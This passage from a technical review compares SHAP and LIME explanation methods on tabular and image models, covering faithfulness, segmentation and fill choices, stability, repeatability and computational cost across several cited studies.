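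Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the differences SHAP found were real. If two models have different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This did not hold in 76% of the housing pairs and 66% of the wine pairs where SHAP's top features differed. They conclude that such differences often come from the explanation method rather than the models. That conclusion may be too strong, because the check also measures sensitivity to a shift, which SHAP values aren't designed to show.

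It's also unclear how much of the result is specific to one version of SHAP, because Spieker and colleagues don't say whether they used KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, and either would work on these models.

### Two medical datasets

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor (a method that explains predictions with if-then rules) on each case, picks one method by its scores, and has a language model turn the result into prose. The paper compares the methods on 100 cases from a neural network trained on heart disease data with 13 features and 100 from a random forest trained on thyroid cancer data with 16.

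LIME had lower (better) infidelity on both datasets. The difference was clear on the thyroid data, where LIME averaged 0.08 and SHAP 0.23. On the heart data the averages were 0.30 and 0.36, but the standard deviations across patients were about 0.4, so this gap could easily be due to chance. LIME's explanations also changed far less than SHAP's when the heart patients' data changed slightly (0.16 vs. 1.76), but only a little less on the thyroid data (1.65 vs. 1.97).

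Corrales and colleagues don't report how they changed the inputs when they measured infidelity, so we can't tell whether LIME would also have won with features replaced by averages. Their result therefore may not contradict KernelSHAP's lead in the 32-dataset benchmark, although it seems to.

SHAP scored higher on satisfaction, averaging 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7 and 3.9 for LIME. A language model gave these ratings by filling in a questionnaire, and Corrales and colleagues plan to repeat the test with people.

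### A ranking that changes with the weights

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) combines multiple scores using ten mathematical procedures, each of which ranks explanation methods from a table of scores and weights. A method then gets one point for every rival it beats in each ranking. The paper applies this to three examples and repeats each with different weights to see whether the winner changes.

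LIME won the first example and 98.5% of its reruns, but that example compared image explanations rated by 70 people, so the result doesn't apply to tabular data. TreeSHAP won the second, in which a doctor wants to explain a random forest that predicts diabetes. It scored 19 of a possible 20 points, against 6 for KernelSHAP and 5 for LIME, and stayed first in 94.3% of the reruns. The scores came from an earlier study, and the weights came from a formula that favours criteria on which the methods differ most and gave no weight to those on which they tied. Weights set this way can't reflect what the doctor needs from an explanation.

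The third example uses German Credit, a dataset of loan applications, and compares the methods on 23 criteria, which include people's answers to survey questions. SHAP came first with 29 of 30 points, and LIME came second with 20. But in 200 reruns with altered weights, LIME came first 81.5% of the time and SHAP 15%, so the paper calls LIME the more robust choice.

The way the paper altered the weights undermines that conclusion. It added the same number, between −0.4 and 0.4, to all 23 weights and rescaled them to add up to 1. Because the weights average only 0.043, adding 0.4 makes them nearly equal. Subtracting 0.4 makes them all negative, and rescaling then makes them positive again but in reverse order, so the most important criterion becomes the least important. Eight of the 20 alterations reverse the order. Under the two smallest alterations, SHAP came first in 18 of 20 reruns.

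LIME's success in the reruns shows that it would win if all 23 criteria counted about equally, but a bank that cares most about the criteria with the largest original weights would still choose SHAP. Neither result shows which method describes the credit model more accurately, because the ranking combines accuracy with other qualities.

### Earlier benchmarks

Naretto, Bodria and colleagues had already found the same split between measures in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022). They tested logistic regression, XGBoost and CatBoost (another boosted-tree model) on census, credit and criminal-justice data. They explained 50 test records for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and LIME used 5,000 samples per explanation.

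LIME led on fidelity in all nine combinations, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99, while KernelSHAP scored between 0.43 and 0.91. But fidelity here meant how often a simple model agreed with the black box. LIME fits such a model as part of its method, and Naretto and colleagues scored it on the same samples used to fit it. SHAP doesn't produce one, so they built one from its attributions. On a removal test similar to the faithfulness estimate, KernelSHAP led in eight of the nine combinations. For example, it scored 0.36 on the census data with XGBoost, while LIME scored 0.03.

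Naretto and colleagues' stability results are hard to use. They divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and take the largest ratio, so a higher number should mean a less stable explanation, but they treat higher numbers as better. By their formula, LIME was more stable than SHAP in six of the nine combinations, although the paper describes SHAP as more stable.

### Settings that can decide the result

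The effect of a fixed kernel width in LIME depends heavily on the number of columns in the dataset. Pereira and colleagues set the width to 0.1 for every dataset. If an altered row differs from the original by 0.1 in each of four columns, its distance from the original is 0.2, and the exponential kernel gives it a weight of about 0.02. With 92 columns, the distance is 0.96 and the weight is about 10⁻⁴⁰, so the row has practically no influence on the fit. LIME's software avoids this by setting the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which would give the row a weight close to 1 in both cases. Pereira and colleagues limit their criticism of LIME to the kernel settings they tested.

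Two hundred samples are also very few for datasets with this many features. By default, LIME's software uses 5,000, and KernelSHAP's would use about 2,230 for 92 features. With 1,776 features, a regression on 200 samples has far more unknowns than observations, so many different sets of attributions fit the samples equally well.

This shortage may largely explain KernelSHAP's high sensitivity. If the software draws new random samples for every explanation, sampling noise looks like a reaction to the changed input. Ablation has no sampling noise, and it was less sensitive than KernelSHAP in all 20 comparisons. In the band with the most accurate models, ablation also spread importance about as widely as if ten features had mattered equally, compared with about 67 for LIME and 89 for KernelSHAP. Some of the wider spread may come from interactions that ablation misses, but noise in the attributions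 of unimportant features would also widen it.

Pereira and colleagues also used one-hot encoding, which raises a further problem. It turns a category such as occupation into a separate yes-or-no column for each value. KernelSHAP can then create a person with no occupation, and LIME's Gaussian noise can create one who is 0.9 nurse and 0.1 teacher. LIME's standard tabular software instead draws a whole occupation at a time. The encoding also divides one feature's importance among several columns, which can push occupation down the ranking even if the model relies on it heavily.

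Whether LIME bins numerical columns can also affect the result. If it does, its stability score depends on how many of the test's changes to the inputs cross a bin boundary. Patel found that changing how numerical features were represented in census data changed LIME's attributions but barely changed its surrogate's R², so a benchmark that scored only R² would have missed the difference.

For SHAP, the choice of background data can matter as much as the choice between SHAP and LIME. *VARSHAP* compares eight variants of three methods on wine data, medical data from people with Parkinson's disease, and small images of digits treated as 64 columns. The table shows average ranks (1 is the best possible) for two versions of KernelSHAP and for whichever of three LIME settings did best on each test. Some tests replace features with random values, and others use a constant called "black", a term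 from image tests.

| Test | KernelSHAP, background from data | KernelSHAP, background of zeros | LIME, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, random values | 2.13 | 5.63 | 6.38 |
| Faithfulness correlation, "black" | 6.63 | 3.75 | 3.13 |
| Faithfulness estimate, random values | 2.13 | 5.63 | 6.63 |
| Faithfulness estimate, "black" | 6.63 | 3.88 | 3.00 |
| Largest change after a small input change | 2.29 | 5.00 | 6.43 |
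| Change relative to the change in input | 5.43 | 2.86 | 2.71 |

KernelSHAP with real background data was far ahead of LIME when the test used one replacement value and far behind it when the test used another. KernelSHAP with a background of zeros ranked closer to LIME than to KernelSHAP with real background data. A study that compares "SHAP" with "LIME" without specifying the background or replacement value could therefore find either method better on these models and datasets.

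The version of SHAP can make a similar difference. In the diabetes example, switching from KernelSHAP to TreeSHAP mattered much more than switching from LIME to KernelSHAP.

### Results that hold across different settings

KernelSHAP outperforms LIME on tests that replace features with typical values in studies with quite different settings, and with logistic regression, boosted trees and other models. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME 200 samples and a very narrow kernel, while Naretto and colleagues gave it 5,000 samples, so a shortage of samples can't fully explain KernelSHAP's lead. These results are good evidence that KernelSHAP, with suitable background data, is the better choice for estimating what happens when a feature returns to a typical value.

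The lead doesn't extend to every test of faithfulness. Tests that score only the order in which features are removed usually show small differences on real data. LIME and SHAP had almost equal selectivity in the 32-dataset benchmark, and they scored within 0.002 of each other in Katakam's removal test on income and credit data. For small shifts in a feature, the evidence leans towards LIME, particularly when it runs without binning. Spieker and colleagues found small gaps, but Bilodeau and colleagues found a larger advantage in some of their tabular tests.

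Studies disagree about whether SHAP or LIME is more stable. Pereira and colleagues and Corrales and colleagues both found LIME more stable, but *VARSHAP* reports opposite results for two stability measures on the same data. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP's feature rankings generally more reliable than LIME's for random forests and support vector machines, though it does not name an overall winner. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested both methods on neural networks and found them so much less stable than DeepLIFT that it left both out of its main analysis.

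A bank comparing the methods on its own model could avoid several of these problems by increasing the number of samples until the attributions stop changing, treating each categorical variable as one feature, and reporting results for more than one replacement value. It could also score random attributions to see whether the score can detect a bad explanation, and score ablation to see how much of a high score comes from copying the test.

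## Comparisons on image classifiers

Image benchmarks don't show that SHAP is better than LIME, or the reverse. LIME and KernelSHAP score about equally on some tests of faithfulness, and LIME leads on others. On tests of whether an explanation highlights the right object, the ranking can flip when researchers process the same explanations differently. Researchers also choose how to divide the image into features and what to replace hidden parts with, and these decisions can matter as much as the choice of method.

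### Dividing the picture into segments

A 224-by-224 photograph, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. Hiding one pixel rarely changes a classifier's output noticeably, and no method could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of hidden pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore usually treat superpixels as the features, so every pixel in a superpixel gets the same attribution.

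Keak's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, shows how the number of superpixels affects LIME's explanation of a photograph of a golden retriever on a road. With 30 superpixels, some contained both dog and road, so LIME highlighted the road too. With 100, the dog's ears, eyes and mouth were in separate superpixels. With 200, the superpixels were so small that it was hard to relate the five highest-scoring ones to a dog.

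Researchers' settings vary just as widely. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, used 50 superpixels for LIME, while Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, used 20, 100 or 200. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allowed up to 150 superpixels and kept each one visible with probability 0.7. That probability can also change the attributions, because each superpixel's coefficient then mainly reflects images in which most of the others are visible.

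Rashid and colleagues isolated the effect of segmentation using ShapBPT, a variant of SHAP that builds its segments by merging neighbouring regions of similar colour. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they kept the classifier and the number of model runs fixed but ignored colour when merging regions. The best overlap between the explanation and the object's outline fell by 24%.

### Filling in a hidden segment

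LIME and KernelSHAP hide a superpixel by replacing its pixels with a fill. LIME's software uses the superpixel's own average colour or black, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's fill as an average of neighbouring pixels. If a superpixel shows plain blue sky, filling it with its own average colour changes nothing, so both methods will give it zero attribution even if the classifier relies heavily on the sky. Black avoids this problem but puts a sharp-edged dark patch in the photograph, and the patch's outline may still reveal what it covers.

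*Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight simple fills with LIME, including averages of the superpixel, its neighbours and the whole image. For a photograph of a sticking plaster, none of them made the plaster the most important superpixel. The paper's own method did, by painting in realistic content. This is one photograph, so it doesn't show how often the simple fills fail.

Danese and colleagues compared fills within WaFR, their own method for searching an image for important regions. Using a coarse, blocky version of the original image instead of plain grey raised the share of attribution near the defects in photographs of industrial products by 0.093. The gap between LIME and KernelSHAP on the same dataset was 0.060.

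The fill also affects tests that score explanations by removing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) used deletion curves to score more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods depended on whether the test replaced pixels with noise, a single colour, a local average or a partly filtered version of the image.

### Versions of SHAP for images

KernelSHAP on superpixels is the version of SHAP closest to LIME. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's hierarchical method, doesn't need superpixels. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then keeps cutting the pieces that seem most important until it has used its allotted model runs. To score one half, it averages what that half adds to the model's output when the other half is hidden and when the other half is visible. It scores smaller pieces the same way, but always shows or hides the more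 distant parts of the image as whole blocks.

PartitionSHAP's attributions, called Owen values, depend on where it cuts the image. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a dog's ear, nose and paw are all visible and 0 otherwise. KernelSHAP, with these three parts as its features, assigns 1/3 to each. If PartitionSHAP's first cut separates the paw from the ear and nose, the paw gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. All three parts affect the classifier's output in the same way, so the paw's larger share comes entirely from the cut.

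Deep SHAP, the SHAP package's Gradient Explainer, and Grad-CAM (a popular method that uses gradients to find the regions that activated the network's later layers) all need access to the network's internals. LIME doesn't, so if one of them beats it, the extra access may be the reason.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee tested explanation methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used each method to identify which pixels led a digit-recognition network to classify an image as an 8 rather than a 3. They then masked 20% of the pixels, chosen by each method's attributions, and measured how far the log-odds moved from 8 towards 3. They repeated this on 20 random images, using 50,000 samples per explanation for both KernelSHAP and LIME. They report that the log-odds moved further with methods closer to SHAP values.

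Lundberg and Lee originally left LIME out because its standard software uses superpixels, which don't suit digits. After a reviewer objected, they added a version of LIME that works on single pixels.

The test has one advantage over most tests on photographs. Erasing the left-hand strokes of an 8 can leave a realistic 3, so the network doesn't have to classify a picture full of grey patches. But 20 images, one small network and one pair of digits are weak evidence for a general claim. Lundberg and Lee also adapted LIME's software instead of putting LIME's kernel into their own, so the two methods may have differed in their sampling and in how they limited the number of features, as well as in their weights.

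### Later comparisons

*Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods* (Kuszewska and Charytanowicz, 2026, *Journal of Computer Sciences Institute*) compares Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME on three sets of images. Its fidelity score has a maximum of 1, and a higher score means the explanation agrees more closely with the model's output.

| Images | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
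| Handwritten Polish characters | 0.682 | 0.725 | 0.417 |
| Brain scans, with and without tumours | 0.950 | 0.804 | 0.781 |
| X-rays of wheat grains | 0.717 | 0.898 | 0.318 |

SHAP beat LIME on all three datasets, by as little as 0.02 on the brain scans and as much as 0.58 on the wheat grains. On the handwritten characters, LIME scored higher than SHAP on comprehensiveness (0.603 to 0.325) and sufficiency (0.446 to 0.356). Higher is better on both measures in this study.

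The wheat data also came as a table of measurements such as length and circumference. For a network trained on that table, SHAP's lead over LIME in fidelity was smaller, at 0.671 to 0.557. SHAP also led on wine data, by 0.521 to 0.350, but LIME led on the small Iris flower dataset, by 0.961 to 0.881. LIME's much worse result on the wheat X-rays may therefore reflect a poor choice of superpixels, though the two wheat classifiers also differed. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz don't state which version of SHAP they used, how they segmented the images or what fill they used, so readers can't attribute the gaps to the methods themselves.

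Danese and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They explained the predictions of two standard networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. According to their settings, LIME and KernelSHAP each used 50 superpixels from the same segmentation algorithm and about 1,000 model runs per image. PartitionSHAP used 5,000 runs and a blurred fill for hidden regions. The settings don't specify a fill for LIME or KernelSHAP, so the fills may have differed.

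The table shows deletion and insertion scores and a rank-based version of faithfulness correlation. The last row comes from a separate test on grids of four photographs, each from a different class. It shows how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph.

| Test | LIME | KernelSHAP | PartitionSHAP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: deletion (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.152 |
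| ResNet-50: insertion | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.734 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-50: faithfulness correlation | 0.391 | 0.397 | 0.494 | −0.050 |
| VGG16: deletion (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| VGG16: insertion | 0.635 | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| VGG16: faithfulness correlation | 0.388 | 0.386 | 0.533 | −0.043 |
| Photograph grid: share on the right photograph | 0.627 | 0.846 | 0.748 | 0.250 |

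LIME and KernelSHAP were practically tied on deletion and faithfulness correlation. LIME was clearly ahead on insertion, and KernelSHAP was clearly ahead on the photograph grid. PartitionSHAP beat KernelSHAP by a wide margin on everything except the grid, so on most of these tests the version of SHAP mattered more than the choice between LIME and KernelSHAP. (None of the tests asks how the output responds to very small changes, at which Bilodeau and colleagues found every method close to chance on images.)

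The deletion scores for VGG16 are not very reliable, because random maps scored better than both LIME and KernelSHAP. Removing scattered pixels may disrupt the network more than removing whole superpixels, even when those superpixels are the important ones.

Recent versions of the KernelSHAP software give nonzero scores to at most ten features by default, which could explain why LIME and KernelSHAP each clearly won one test. If Danese and colleagues kept this default, about 40 of the 50 superpixels would have tied at zero. That would hurt KernelSHAP on the insertion test, which requires a ranking of the whole image, and help it on the grid test, where small positive scores on the wrong photographs count against a method.

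### Scores for finding the right object

Localisation scores compare an explanation with a region that someone has marked, such as the outline of a dog or a tumour. One such score is the share of an explanation's positive attribution that falls inside a box around the marked region. Danese and colleagues calculated it for large photographs of industrial products with defects (the VisA and Real-IAD datasets) and for sections of lymph-node slides with tumours. They then recalculated it using only the highest-scoring 0.1% of pixels in each explanation.

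| Images | LIME, whole map | KernelSHAP, whole map | LIME, top 0.1% | KernelSHAP, top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA | 0.056 | 0.116 | 0.413 | 0.159 |
| Real-IAD | 0.093 | 0.243 | 0.586 | 0.305 |
| Tumour sections | 0.064 | 0.148 | 0.125 | 0.169 |

KernelSHAP led on all three datasets when the evaluation used the whole attribution map. When the evaluation used only the top pixels, LIME led by a wide margin on both sets of industrial photographs. LIME often put its highest attributions in the right place, but it also gave positive attributions to large areas elsewhere.

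Another of their results suggests that the two methods didn't use comparable segments on large images. In a synthetic test, a network had to detect a checkerboard pattern between 16 and 256 pixels wide. On images 8,192 pixels wide, LIME's highest-scoring pixel was on the pattern 49% of the time and KernelSHAP's 0.1% of the time. If each image were split into 50 roughly equal segments, each segment would be about 1,160 pixels across. Even if a method always picked the right segment, a random pixel from it would be on the pattern at most 5% of the time. KernelSHAP's result is consistent with this limit, but LIME's is possible only if its segments were much smaller or very uneven. LIME's lead here, and perhaps its lead on the industrial photographs, probably comes from finer segments.

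LIME and KernelSHAP performed similarly on complete tumour slides. LIME scored 0.744 and KernelSHAP 0.778 on a measure of how well they ranked tumour above nearby tissue, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the margins of error overlapped.

Whichever segments are used, overlap with a marked region measures agreement with the person who marked it. It measures faithfulness only if the model relies on that region, and usually nobody knows whether it does. Danese and colleagues included a control map that is brightest in the middle of every image. On the tumour sections, this map scored 0.681 on the same ranking measure, ahead of KernelSHAP's 0.662 and LIME's 0.599. Because the map uses no information about the network, its score must come from where the tumours were in the images, not from faithfulness.

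The marking can also be incomplete. Keak describes a photograph of several pretzels in which the dataset's annotators had boxed only one. LIME highlighted some of the others and got an overlap of zero, although it had picked out the right kind of object. In Kuszewska and Charytanowicz's brain scans, LIME's highlighted areas only partly covered the tumours, yet its fidelity was almost the same as SHAP's.

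A mismatch between the outline and what the model uses can bias the comparison, although Rashid and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because every method is scored against the same outline. If the model relies on the background, a method that correctly highlights the background scores lower than one whose segments follow the object's edge. For one image network, they found that every method except their own gave a lot of weight to the background. They treated this as confusion, but it may have been an accurate description of the network.

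They avoid this problem in another experiment by replacing the network with a formula that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels still visible, so the object's outline is the correct answer by construction. Their colour-based segments beat PartitionSHAP's rectangles at every number of model runs they tried. Since both methods use the Owen formula, this is good evidence that segmentation matters. It is weaker evidence about LIME and SHAP, because LIME used superpixels from a different algorithm. The same difference affects their main ImageNet comparison, although that one used a grey fill.

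### Whether the weights make the difference

None of these image studies isolates the weighting kernel as the cause of a difference between LIME and SHAP. The digit test matched the features and the number of samples but used separately adapted software. The ImageNet benchmark matched the stated number of superpixels and nearly matched the number of model runs, but the fill and the limit on features may have differed.

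The weights could still matter on images, partly because they determine how much an explanation depends on the fill. With 50 superpixels, KernelSHAP gives about 27% of its total weight to images with one to five superpixels visible, which are almost entirely fill. (This total excludes the fully hidden and fully intact images, which have infinite weight.) If LIME shows each superpixel with a probability of one-half, only about one sample in 500 million will have five or fewer visible. An unnatural fill could therefore distort KernelSHAP's explanation more than LIME's, even if both use the same fill.

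A researcher could compare the two kernels by fitting LIME's and KernelSHAP's regressions to the same superpixels with the same fill, using enough samples for both and no limit on the number of features. Repeating the comparison with grey, blurred and realistic fills would show whether any advantage depends on the fill.

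## Repeatability, stability and computing cost

SHAP's results usually vary less than LIME's when someone reruns the same explanation. On tree models, TreeSHAP removes this variation and runs faster than LIME. But SHAP's results don't generally vary less than LIME's when the input changes slightly or a feature is encoded differently. Researchers use "stability" for all three kinds of variation, which causes much of the apparent conflict between their studies.

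If a bank explains the same refusal twice and gets different numbers, the difference is sampling noise. This is always a fault, because neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Explanations may also differ between two applicants whose incomes are ten euros apart, or for the same applicant after the bank starts storing ages in ten-year bands. In these cases the model itself may be behaving differently, and if it is, a faithful explanation should change.

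### Where the randomness comes from

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so each run fits the surrogate to different copies. If the user limits the number of features, this randomness can also change which features appear in the explanation.

KernelSHAP's randomness comes mainly from how it chooses patterns of present and missing features. With 11 features or fewer, its default budget covers every pattern, so the same background data give the same result every time. With more features, the software starts with the patterns that have the largest weights and samples only from the rest. For 12 features and a budget of 1,500 patterns, it tries all 596 patterns with one to three features present or one to three missing. These carry about 71% of the total weight, excluding the empty and full patterns, so sampling affects only the remaining 29%.

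TreeSHAP calculates exact values, so it has no sampling noise unless the user picks new background rows at random for each run.

### Rerunning the same explanation

Patel measured this noise on 120 people from the Adult census data, using a fixed random forest of 200 trees. He ran KernelSHAP three times for each person and LIME, with binning turned off, five times. Between runs, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points for KernelSHAP and 0.44 for LIME, about five times as much. The typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Both methods typically kept the same three features at the top, so a reader who looks only at those would rarely notice the noise.

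KernelSHAP ran the forest on 60,000 rows (1,500 patterns on 40 background rows each), while LIME ran it on 5,000. This difference favoured KernelSHAP, because sampling noise generally shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. With twelve times as many samples, LIME's noise would fall by a factor of about 3.5, to roughly 1.5 times KernelSHAP's.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (August 2026) gave both methods the same background data and the same number of samples. It explained 50 cases from each of four datasets and ran each method 50 times per case. For every feature, this gives a spread of attributions instead of a single number. The study then measures how far the spreads of two features, p and q, overlap:

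$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance d is 0 if the spreads are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking counts as reliable down to position k if the features in the top k are at least 0.9 apart.

For example, suppose two features have average attributions of 0.30 and 0.28, and each varies between runs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their distance is 0.81, so their order doesn't count as reliable. Four times as many samples would halve the standard deviation and raise the distance to 0.98. The score therefore depends on the method, the sampling budget and how close the features' true attributions are.

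The table shows how often each method's reliable ranking was at least as long as the other's, for random forests. Ties count for both.

| Dataset | SHAP at least as long as LIME | LIME at least as long as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile phone prices | 96% | 16% |

Results for three other types of model were similar. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP gave practically the same numbers on every run. If the diabetes data are the standard set with eight features, KernelSHAP can try all 254 patterns of included and excluded features. LIME can't try every case on numerical data, because it keeps drawing new values.

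This is good evidence that SHAP is more repeatable on small tables. However, the two methods may need different amounts of computation for the same number of samples, because KernelSHAP runs the model on every background row for each pattern, while LIME runs it once per copy.

### Explaining similar inputs

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a credibility index for business data, where small errors are common. They add random noise of about 3% to each numerical value, explain the altered case, and repeat this 20 times. The index is

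$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

where x is the original case, x′ₖ an altered one and φⱼ the attribution of feature j. The weight wⱼ falls with the feature's rank, so a change in the top feature counts twice as much as an equal change in the next one. A score of 1 means that the attributions did not move at all. The table gives averages for three datasets.

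| Model | Churn: SHAP | Churn: LIME | German Credit: SHAP | German Credit: LIME | Staff turnover: SHAP | Staff turnover: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.829 | 0.973 | 0.791 | 0.936 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.812 | 0.894 | 0.654 | 0.808 | 0.669 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.936 | 0.524 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.969 | 0.713 | 0.961 | 0.652 |

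SHAP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but the version tested was TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise. LIME samples randomly, so its explanations would have changed somewhat even if the input had not been altered, and the index counts that change as a reaction to the altered input. Rerunning LIME on the unaltered cases would have shown how much of the gap comes from its sampling noise.

The model also affects the index. Văduva and colleagues retrained the models after adding synthetic examples of the rarer class, a common remedy for unbalanced data. On the staff data, this lowered the index for SHAP on LightGBM from 0.936 to 0.700, which is more than the average gap between SHAP and LIME.

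*Beyond single-model XAI* (October 2025) found the opposite order on neural networks, where TreeSHAP cannot run. It moved each case slightly towards another real case, kept only the altered cases whose predicted class stayed the same, and averaged the rank correlation between the old and new explanations. LIME scored higher than SHAP on all five datasets (0.18 to 0.56 for LIME, 0.09 to 0.36 for SHAP), but both scored far below DeepLIFT (0.79 to 0.98).

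DeepLIFT does not sample, so noise between runs may explain part of its lead. A rank correlation also gives full weight to swaps among features with near-zero attributions, which noise can easily reorder. The credibility index gives those features little weight.

LIME was also less sensitive to small input changes in the 32-dataset benchmark by Pereira and colleagues. Too few samples probably made KernelSHAP look worse there, but SHAP values should change more than slopes even without sampling noise. In the bank's linear model from earlier sections, income has a weight of 4 and an average of 5. If an applicant's income rises from 5.1 to 5.2, its SHAP value doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, while its LIME coefficient without binning stays at 4. Both results are correct, because the score rises by 0.4 and the slope doesn't change.

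The benchmark's very narrow kernel may have made LIME look stable by making its explanations uninformative. When nearly all the altered rows have almost no weight, any penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pulls every coefficient towards zero, whatever the input.

A program that printed "income 3, savings 2, age 1" for every applicant would score 1 on the credibility index, have a rank correlation of 1 between any two inputs, and give a perfectly reliable ranking under the separability measure. It would still be useless, because it would print the same numbers even if the bank's model ignored income. Both Patel and the separability study warn of this limitation in their own measurements.

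### Changing how age is encoded

In the main experiment, Patel rounded ages as described earlier, using three, five or ten bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. For each person, Patel compared how much rounding changed age's attribution with how much rerunning the method alone changed it. The table gives the typical change from rounding as a multiple of the change from rerunning.

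| Bins | KernelSHAP: change relative to its own noise | LIME: change relative to its own noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's attribution for age moved by more than its own noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two, both with three bins. A low ratio for LIME can still reflect a real effect of rounding, because Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding but different draws to measure the noise. A ratio of 0.1 means that the effect was much smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs, so a user who ran LIME once before rounding and once after could not have detected it.

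KernelSHAP's lower noise explains only part of the contrast. Across repeats within each condition, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP's changes were also 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's, as a share of the total attribution.

SHAP may have reacted more because its values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If rounding changes the prediction, some attributions have to change, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb the change. Consistent with this, changes in age's SHAP value correlated with changes in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with −0.16 to 0.24 for LIME. LIME may also have reacted less because it fits one straight line across several bins, which could smooth out the steps that rounding creates. Patel could not separate these explanations but suggests making LIME's kernel narrower than a bin to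 see whether the effect appears.

Whether SHAP's stronger reaction is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. The forest did receive a different age, as Patel's proof of equivalence for KernelSHAP makes explicit, so an explanation of the forest's calculation should reflect that. But an applicant who thinks the number describes the importance of their actual age may be surprised that it depends on the bank's choice of bins.

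The bank would not have noticed this change through the usual checks. The forest separated high earners from the rest almost as well after rounding as before. Yet between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by more than 95% of the changes seen in reruns. The overall ranking of features barely moved, with a typical rank correlation of at least 0.979 for both methods. The change therefore matters most to someone who reads the size of an attribution, such as an auditor comparing age with occupation. These figures come from one feature, one dataset and one forest, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other models.

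### What the calculations cost

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all 2^M subsets of M features, and the model must run on every background row for each subset. With 20 features and 100 background rows, that is about 105 million rows per explanation. A model that handles 100,000 rows a second would take 17 minutes. With 30 features, the same model would take 12 days.

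KernelSHAP samples feature patterns instead of trying them all. In Patel's experiment, one explanation took about 2.5 seconds with a forest chosen partly for its speed. At that rate, trying all 4,096 patterns for the 12 features would have taken about 7 seconds and removed all sampling noise. Trying every pattern is sensible for a bank that has to explain a few refusals with a small model, but each extra feature doubles the time.

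TreeSHAP avoids the doubling of steps with each added feature. For M features and T trees with L leaves each and a maximum depth of D, Lundberg and colleagues reduced the number of steps from the order of TL2ᴹ to the order of TLD². With 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree, a depth of 6 and 20 features, that means roughly 230,000 steps instead of 6.7 billion. These figures are for the version that fills in absent features using the number of training rows that followed each branch. If the user supplies background data, the time also grows with the number of background rows.

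*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* timed TreeSHAP against LIME on XGBoost models with randomly generated data. LIME was considerably slower, and the gap widened as the number of cases or features grew. This result does not apply to KernelSHAP, which ran the model on 12 times as many rows as LIME in Patel's experiment. On images with a single fixed fill, KernelSHAP needs only one model run per pattern, so it takes about as much computation as LIME for the same number of samples.

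### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to sample more altered copies of the input, but neither method's standard software reports how many are enough. Slack and colleagues address this with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each attribution a range of plausible values. With uninformative priors, the middle of the range is the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP estimate. In one criminal-justice case, 100 altered copies gave overlapping ranges, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the ranges were narrow enough to show that the defendant's sex mattered most.

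The user can also choose a margin of error W and estimate the total number of copies needed:

$$N\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}$$

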